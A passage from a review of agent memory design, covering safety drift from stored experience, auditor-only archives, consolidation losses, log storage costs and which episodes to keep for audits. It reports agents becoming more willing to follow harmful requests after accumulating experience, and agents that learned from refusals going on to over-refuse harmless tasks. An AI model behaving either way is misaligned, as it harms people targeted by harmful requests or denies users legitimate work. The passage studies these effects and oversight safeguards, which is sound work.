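In a smaller group of cases, including 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's household cases, the lesson mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. Part of the increase may therefore reflect greater competence, because an agent already willing to follow a harmful instruction could now carry it out.

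An agent in use will also receive harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks. With GPT-4o, experience of carrying out these tasks made the agent steadily less safe. Experience of refusing them largely prevented this decline, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. A system that learns only from successful runs might lose this protection, since its scorer may not count a refusal as a success.

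GPT-4o judged the outcomes, and the main results have no confidence intervals. But the increase is consistent across models and benchmarks, and reviewing lessons one by one would probably not reveal it. A developer could test for it by giving the agent the same set of harmful requests with and without its memory.

### Separating the auditor's access from the agent's

These hazards are easier to manage if the system keeps two stores. The first is an archive that auditors can read but the agent cannot. It holds everything except secrets, which the system should remove before storing anything. The second is a smaller store that the agent searches, with dangerous details and suspect entries left out. Quarantining a single withdrawn item likewise keeps it available to auditors but not to the agent.

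Other readers may need their own versions of the record. *RedAct* (2026) describes one for outsiders that keeps the evidence needed for an audit but generalises details, such as formulas and thresholds, that would let someone copy the agent's skill.

This separation is a disadvantage when the agent itself needs the evidence. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the judging model attributed 26 failures to false or out-of-scope lessons when agents had only the lessons, and 13 when they could also open the source runs. All were on tasks that the agent could do without memory. If the pencil run were only in the auditors' archive, an agent would again have nothing to check the lamp rule against.

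One compromise is to give the agent a redacted, read-only copy of the source runs. This would work for the lamp rule, because the pencil log contains nothing sensitive. It would fail when redaction removes the evidence itself, such as the disability that explains a choice of hotel.

Another option is a separate checking program with access to the archive. The agent could ask it whether any run contradicts the rule, and the program could return the relevant turns from the pencil log. The studies above did not test this arrangement. The checker could be wrong, as the models that Liu and Zhao tested often were, and its replies could reveal what the separation was meant to protect.

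### Details that disappear through consolidation

An agent's own store also has to stay small enough to use. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocam, an agent that repeatedly condenses its history. When the agent finishes part of a task, a model replaces the messages from that part with a short account. Later, another model merges older accounts with newer ones, and the older material becomes more abstract each time.

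Zeng and colleagues traced the record of one ALFWorld episode in which the agent had to put away a remote control. The first account included where the agent had put it. After more consolidation, the episode was just one item in a list of completed tasks, and later its details disappeared.

The same run produced a lesson about desk lamps. It began as a description of one operation, gained support from tasks with other kinds of objects, and eventually became a general statement that no longer listed those objects. The general version may be all the agent needs, but a reader can't tell from it how varied the evidence was.

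Consolidation also changed the explanation of some failures. The agent had run out of moves while looking for an apple and a potato. After it found the same kinds of objects in later tasks, the explanation recorded in its memory was that searching had used too many moves. This may well be correct, but checking it would require the original runs.

Hippocam keeps the original messages, and the agent can open them one layer at a time. Without this ability, the agent's accuracy on a test of long, changing collections of facts fell from 41% to 27%. Each figure comes from a single run of 100 questions.

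On another benchmark, Zeng and colleagues tracked separately stored facts and lessons. When they detected no use of an item between two consolidations, the second consolidation left it unchanged 95.8% of the time. So the remote-control episode also doesn't show that everything unused fades.

### Notes that change and a history that doesn't

*Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. The program around the agent records each episode, including images, actions and outcomes. The agent writes its own notes, plans and procedures, which link to the episodes. Consolidation changes only what the agent wrote, so the design follows the more workable version of DeChant's fourth principle.

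In a Minecraft run, the agent took a pale animal on a hillside for a sheep and planned to go back for food. It then enlarged the stored image and saw a wolf, so it corrected the note and looked for food elsewhere. With only a written summary that mentioned a sheep, it could not have made this correction. In another run, the agent traced an earlier death in lava to a stored procedure that had released the "sneak" key, and it disabled that procedure.

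The images also improved overall results. With GPT-6-Astra, the agent averaged 16 of 24 milestones over three runs of the longest task, compared with 9.7 over three runs without access to stored images. But images take up most of the space. In one run of 12,000 steps and 636 episodes, they took up 720 megabytes and everything else took up 46. Deleting them would free 94% of that storage but would also remove the evidence that the supposed sheep was a wolf.

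### How much space a record needs

Text logs are much smaller. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) measured 433 complete event logs from programming tasks. The median log was 380 kilobytes and the longest was 3.4 megabytes. At the median size, a million episodes would fit on an ordinary disk, taking 380 gigabytes, so storage alone is seldom a good reason to discard them.

Much of the space a record takes up may come from how the system writes it. *Hearsay* (2026) measured an independent log of coding agents. The log's necessary contents were 1.08 times the size of the agents' own records, but the stored log was 2.78 times their size. Two of the three agent programs rewrote their whole history file at every step, and the logger saved every version. Writing a log can also be slow. In *Traceable World State* (2026), each record took up about 634 bytes, but adding 500 of them took 52 seconds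 because the program checked the entire chain before each addition.

To help decide what to remove, *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) sorts the stored data into four groups:

- decisions, which are the model's outputs
- observations, such as tool results
- derivations, such as snapshots and summaries
- duplicates of data already stored.

Duplicates are the safest records to remove, as long as one copy and the references to it remain. A system usually can't regenerate model outputs or some tool results. Deleting derived records can also cause losses, because a snapshot can be the only way to start a counterfactual replay, and a model may not write the same summary twice.

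### Which episodes to keep

A developer may still have to discard whole episodes, for instance because they contain video or personal data. Suppose that 200 episodes include 4 that contradict a lesson, and the developer keeps each episode with a probability of 10%. The chance of losing all four is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. To have a 95% chance of keeping at least one, the developer would need to keep about 53% of all the episodes.

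Three rules that favour informative episodes do better, but each has gaps. The first keeps every failure. The second keeps surprises, meaning episodes that turned out differently from what the agent expected or a lesson implied. The third keeps every episode listed as a source for a lesson still in use. The lamp rule can serve as an example lesson, with the vase run, the pencil run and two invented episodes as its four counterexamples.

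| Counterexample | Keep failures | Keep surprises | Keep cited episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase run: the agent followed the rule, claimed success and failed | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Pencil run: a success that the lesson writer read before adding the false words | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Book run: the agent expected the task to end when the lamp came on, but it ended only after the agent picked up the book | Lost | Kept | Lost |
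| Mug run: an earlier success with the same sequence of events, which the lesson writer never read | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The rule for failures misses every success that contradicts the lesson. The rule for surprises misses the pencil and mug runs because no lamp rule existed yet to produce a wrong prediction. The rule for cited episodes keeps the pencil run only if the lesson cites the whole batch that the lesson writer read. Once someone withdraws the lesson, that rule no longer protects the run, and the system might discard the evidence that would stop the lesson writer from repeating the mistake.

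All three rules together would still lose the mug run. Keeping a random 10% of the remaining episodes would give it a one-in-ten chance of being kept. The random sample also helps an auditor estimate how common a problem is. The three rules deliberately collect unusual episodes, but the auditor can correct for that bias by counting each randomly kept episode ten times, if the system recorded how it chose each one.

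The developer can check all 200 episodes against the existing lessons before discarding any, and keep every episode that contradicts one. This could save the mug run, but it would not protect evidence against lessons that nobody has written yet. For those, removing bulky or sensitive fields from each episode is safer than discarding whole episodes. A short text log of the mug run would be enough to refute the lamp rule.
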